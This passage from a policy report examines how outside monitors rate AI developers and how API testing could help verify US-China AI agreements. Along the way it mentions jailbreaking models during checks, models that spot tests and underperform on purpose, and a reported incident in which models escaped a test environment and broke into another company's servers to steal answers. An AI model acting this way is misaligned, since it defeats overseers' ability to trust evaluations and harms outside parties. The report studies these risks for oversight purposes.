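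Document-based scorecards have the same problem. The *AI Safety Index*'s indicators include taking part in its survey and endorsing an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence. A company can do both without changing a model or a safety procedure. The five companies that returned the survey are the top five in the ranking. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also earns credit and gives reviewers more good practices to reward. A company could also raise its SaferAI score by copying suggested wording into its framework without following it.

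An improved score can still be useful, because employees, customers and regulators can hold a company to a published promise, even one it wrote only to please a rater. But a monitor that wants to claim that it influenced safety needs evidence from something it did not score.

### How a study could show influence

Researchers can't learn much by comparing rated developers with unrated ones, because monitors choose the largest and most capable developers, which also face the most regulation and press coverage. Researchers could instead compare different findings about the same developer, since regulation and press coverage would affect all of them.

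SaferAI's method suits such an experiment. A monitor would score new criteria, then publish a randomly chosen half of its suggestions at once and hold back the rest for a year. Before starting, it would give the full list to a third party so that nobody could alter it later. At the end of the year, reviewers who did not know which suggestions had been public would check which ones the companies had adopted. If companies adopted the published suggestions more often, publication would be the likely cause.

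Suppose the monitor has 780 suggestions and publishes 390. Companies adopt 12% of the published ones and 6% of the others. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 points if every decision is independent. But a company that rewrites its framework may adopt many suggestions at once, so the true margin would be wider and the study would need more companies or several years. Companies might also fix unpublished problems while working on related published ones, which would make the measured effect too small.

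If a monitor finds something that puts people in serious danger, such as a working jailbreak for biological weapons, it should not hold the finding back. It could send the finding to the developer privately and record the date, the developer's reply and any later change. It could then rerun the test with private questions. This would be better evidence of how the developer responded than a public announcement made months later, though it would not show what the developer would have done otherwise.

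Developers could supply some of the missing evidence. Before an outside test, a company could state what it would do at each result, such as delaying the release of weights if a model completed a simulated attack in more than a fifth of attempts. If the company then acted as stated, there would be a record linking the rating to its decision. Moonshot's rule about the cyber frontier could work this way if the company let an outside monitor run the comparison before it published the weights.

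## Whether outside monitoring can support international coordination

Governments could also promise each other what they will do if a test gives a certain result, and outside monitors could help check those promises. In less demanding ways, monitors can help countries coordinate by supplying evidence for a shared understanding of the risks and by developing test methods that several countries use. Monitors already do both to some extent, but they do not yet verify promises because the United States and China have not made each other any that are specific enough for a test to check.

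### A shared picture of the risks

The main shared document is the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Twenty-nine national governments back it, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). When the 2026 edition came out in February, Time magazine reported that China, Britain and the European Union supported it but that the United States, which had supported the report the year before, had declined to.

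The report gives negotiators a common vocabulary by sorting the risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes using these categories to organise talks between China and the United States. The 2026 edition of the report also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which gives the governments that back it a common reason to be cautious about good test results.

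The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities from a May 2026 conference. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab, Alibaba, Huawei, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and the British, Japanese and Korean government institutes. None of the contributors was from CAISI. They took part as individuals, so the document doesn't commit their employers or governments to anything.

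Even so, the document settles some questions that usually divide people along national lines. It puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. That range includes CAISI's 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and UK AISI's 4 to 7 months for hacking, but not the 2 months that DeepSeek's own figures implied. It also says that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse.

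Some outside monitors helped write the Consensus, so it does not independently confirm what such monitors have found. Concordia AI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Future of Life Institute each had someone on its steering committee. It is valuable for diplomacy because Chinese and Western experts put their names to the same text.

### Common test methods

Government institutes have practised testing together since 2024 through an international network. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It ran three joint exercises in its first year:

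| Exercise | Models | Subjects | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, false statements about a supplied text, multilingual ability | Seemingly minor differences in method can change the results |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, in ten languages | Safeguards vary with language, and AI graders don't always agree with human ones |
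| July 2025 | A mix of open-weight and closed models | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks | The testers studied how to run such tests, not which model did best |

The February exercise is the most useful to outside monitors. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including French, Telugu and Kiswahili, and had both people and AI models grade the answers. A monitor that tests only in English and relies on an AI model for grading would miss both problems the institutes found.

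China is not a member of the network and took no part, although Mandarin and Cantonese were among the ten languages. The participants listed for the July exercise don't include the United States either. China has its own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). There is no technical barrier to it repeating the February exercise, because anyone can download both models.

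### What the China–US talks said about testing

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The talks produced no joint statement and no specific project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

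Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start again. The two governments' statements since then have become slightly more specific about testing:

- **September.** After a summit in Washington, both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The White House also announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. It was not clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
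- **10 November.** The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
- **19 November.** After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed a definition, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. He also said he opposed strong regulation.

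Bessent was talking about exchanging methods, which is much easier than exchanging results. If the two countries published how they test for a danger, monitors in both could run the same procedure on any public model without waiting for another summit. To keep the tests private, the testers would have to share only the procedure and withhold the tasks from the rival government.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also wants the talks to start with testing for extreme risks, because tests in both countries are new and mostly not standardised. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adopts the idea of "parallel" action, in which each side shares its evaluations and safety techniques without asking for anything in return. This approach needs no verification, because neither side's conduct depends on the other's, but it can't restrain a country that would take a precaution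 only if its rival did the same.

Testers need to agree on terminology before they can compare results, and experts have worked on this in unofficial talks. At a meeting in Dubai in November 2025, Chinese and US experts discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). Xiao suggests adding a joint technical working group that meets regularly, but warns that Chinese and US researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet.

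Another obstacle is that most people who know how to test models can't make policy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that combines testing skill with political authority. Outside monitors have the skill but no authority. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* suggests bringing them in by having Washington invite public comments on the agenda, including on early signs of risk from new open-weight models. Monitors could respond with results they already have.

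In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety and that Washington should combine a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure on export controls. Former officials cited by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, see talks as useful because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Testing public models gives some of the same insight, even if McGuire is right about Beijing's intentions.

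### Checking a rival without its permission

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences and long-range missiles. Neither would let the other's inspectors in, so each monitored the other from outside with its own satellites and other sensors. In arms control, these methods are called national technical means.

The two 1972 agreements protected this spying. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them. The agreements also limited things that a satellite could count, such as missile silos.

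Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile, so the SALT II treaty of 1979 set a rule that once a country had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. The treaty never entered into force. Later treaties, beginning with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, added inspections on the ground.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and co-authors, considers how national technical means could detect secret training runs and data centres. The means it lists are satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. It doesn't list testing a rival's models through an API, which makes sense, since a customer can't see a training run or a data centre.

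Like national technical means such as satellites, API testing requires no help from the other government. But it depends on permission that a satellite doesn't need to pass overhead, and a monitor can lose API access at any time, as the US order of June 2026 showed. Downloaded weights are more like satellites in this respect, because nobody can take them back.

### A worked agreement

Suppose the United States and China agree that no company will offer a model that can solve more than half of 200 agreed hacking exercises, unless safeguards keep customers from using that ability. The agreement and its numbers are invented. A US monitor wants to check a closed Chinese model and has only a customer's access. It could proceed like this:

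1. It lists the models that the company sells, from the price list and documentation.
2. It opens an account in its own name and asks a partner to open an ordinary one. It compares the replies to see whether both accounts reach the same model.
3. It runs the 200 exercises with the safeguards on, using the tools and token budget that the agreement specifies, and counts refusals separately.
4. If the model refuses, the monitor rewords the requests and tries jailbreaks.
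5. It saves the transcripts so that the company and the Chinese government can repeat the test.

For this agreement, it matters much less than usual that a monitor may be unable to tell a refusal from an inability:

| The model | What the monitor finds | Does the company comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, without safeguards | High score, few refusals | No |
| Strong, with working safeguards | Many refusals, low score | Yes |
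| Weak, without safeguards | Few refusals, low score | Yes |
| Weak, with safeguards | Many refusals, low score | Yes |

The monitor may confuse the second and fourth rows, but the company complies in both. The first row is a breach, and it is the only case in which nothing prevents customers from using the model's ability. Negotiators who want a promise that outsiders can check should therefore base it on what customers can get from the model rather than on what the model can do inside the company.

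A low score doesn't prove compliance, because the tester may have failed to draw out the model's full abilities, or the model may have detected the test and underperformed. A partial remedy, based on the SALT II rule, would be to class a model as strong permanently once any recognised tester has shown that it can exceed the limit. The company would then have to show that its safeguards work.

Chance could also lead one government to falsely accuse another, which would be seriously harmful. A model with exactly a 50% chance on each exercise would solve 115 or more of the 200 about 2% of the time. If 20 companies each sold a model right at the limit, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one would score that high by luck. The agreement could require a second run on new exercises before either side makes a complaint.

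### Whom the limit would bind

The choice of test would determine which companies the promise affects. A 50% limit on ExploitBench would have required safeguards for the leading US models but not for Kimi K3. On Moonshot's own test, the same limit would have applied to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Safeguards are harder to define for open-weight models. If trained refusals count, a company can comply by publishing a strong model whose refusals others can remove by retraining it. If they don't count, the agreement bans strong open-weight models. The ban would mainly affect Chinese companies, and a Chinese negotiator could reasonably see it as a US attempt to handicap them.

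The US could also check Chinese models more easily than China could check US models. US testers can download most of the strong Chinese models and run them with no company watching. Chinese testers would need the APIs of US companies that don't sell to them, so China would be accepting a promise it couldn't reliably verify.

Negotiators could fix this by copying the 1972 rule against interference. Each country would guarantee the other's monitor an account at the normal price, with no special treatment and no suspension for running the agreed tests. The arrangement would depend on consent, so outside testing would lose one of its advantages. It would still require much less of the companies than admitting foreign inspectors.

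### What the monitor would miss

A company could satisfy the agreement while doing things that worry its rival much more. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal evaluation escaped their sealed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the test's answers. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) points out that this happened inside a private research environment, before the period in which US authorities can review a new model. No customer in any country could have detected the danger, and the hypothetical agreement would not have covered it because OpenAI wasn't offering those models to anyone.

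Other methods could cover some of what an API hides:

| What the rival wants to know | What a customer can see | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a company uses unguarded models internally | Nothing | Inspections of the developer, whistleblowers |
| Whether it has a stronger unreleased model | Nothing | Inspections, records of computing use |
| Whether it has started a large training run | Nothing | Satellite images, energy use, records kept by chips |
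| Whether chosen customers get a version without safeguards | Nothing, unless one of them talks | Inspection of contracts and access records |
| Whether testers get a different model from other customers | Sometimes, by comparing accounts | Hardware that proves which model gave an answer |

A company that wanted to cheat would probably first try giving foreign accounts a well-guarded model and domestic customers an unguarded one, because this takes little effort. Existing tests for model substitution help only if the monitor has a sample from the domestic service to compare. If that service required a local phone number or an identity check, a foreign monitor might never get one, and using a false identity would give the company a good excuse to reject the results.

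Proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on computing hardware and inspections. Yonadav Shavit described one such scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips in large data centres would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the record and that the run followed the rules. Tracking chip sales would make it harder to train a model on undeclared chips.

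Wasil and co-authors propose combining national technical means with inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers, and with chips that report their location or use. The research priorities in the Singapore Consensus include hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a commitment without revealing proprietary information. This suggests that governments can't yet rely on such hardware.

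None of these proposals depends on API tests, but such tests could complement them well. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, a worldwide network of sensors detects suspicious events, and a member can then request an on-site inspection. No such inspection has taken place because the treaty has not entered into force. For AI, a high score on a public model could similarly entitle the other side to ask questions or send inspectors. Testing every model on the market costs little, and inspectors could concentrate on the few companies whose results didn't match their promises.

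This design would work only for breaches involving models on the market. A country worried about secret training runs would have to start by tracking chips and electricity use, because API tests could reveal those runs only months later, and only if the company sold access to the model.

### Whether the other side would believe the result

A monitor's finding is of little use in diplomacy if the accused country assumes the finding is propaganda. When NIST released CAISI's report on DeepSeek in 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His statement gave Chinese officials good reason to think that CAISI's task was to show that China was losing.

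Chinese findings about US models meet the same suspicion. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Xiao sees this and Washington's scrutiny of Chinese AI products as part of one pattern, in which distrust has spread to security testing. Chinese officials have also objected more generally to Washington's use of security arguments. The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism" after Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and Xi warned in July against stretching the concept of national security.

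How much a repeated test should change an official's mind depends on who repeats it. Suppose the official thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has broken the agreement. A rival country's monitor reports 90% of real breaches but, through bias or carelessness, also reports a breach in 30% of cases where there is none. Its accusation should raise the official's estimate only to 25%. If a second tester, who also detects 90% of breaches but has a false-alarm rate of 5%, independently finds the same thing, the estimate should rise to 86%.

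The best second tester is one whose country would prefer the opposite result. If a Chinese laboratory confirmed a US finding about a Chinese model, Beijing would find it hard to dismiss. Testers in both countries have already reported results that favored the other's models. Tong and colleagues, at a Beijing institute, ranked Claude models safest, and CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. API tests are much better suited to such confirmation than inspections are, because a rival can repeat them for a few thousand dollars without asking anyone to admit inspectors.

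A third country could also do the monitoring. Chatham House argues that the capacity to evaluate models matters more than where they come from, and that UK AISI's technical credibility gives Britain a role. Beijing may not see UK AISI as neutral, since it tested Kimi K3 jointly with its US counterpart, CAISI. Singapore looks better placed, because its institute has run tests with Western institutes and its conference brought together staff from Chinese laboratories and US companies.

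Companies on both sides would still have an incentive to train their models on the agreed exercises. Each country could write half of the exercises in secret and publish a digital fingerprint of them in advance, so it could not change them afterwards. Both would reveal their halves on the day of the test. Each exercise could be used only once, and new ones are expensive to write.

The two governments could try much of this before making any commitments to each other. CAISI and a Chinese institute could each download the same two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, run the same exercises on their own machines and exchange transcripts. Neither would need an account, a company's cooperation or a concession from the other side. If their scores agreed, each government would have a reason to take the other's next report more seriously. If the scores differed, the transcripts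 would help show whether the cause was the set-up, the grading or a more serious problem.
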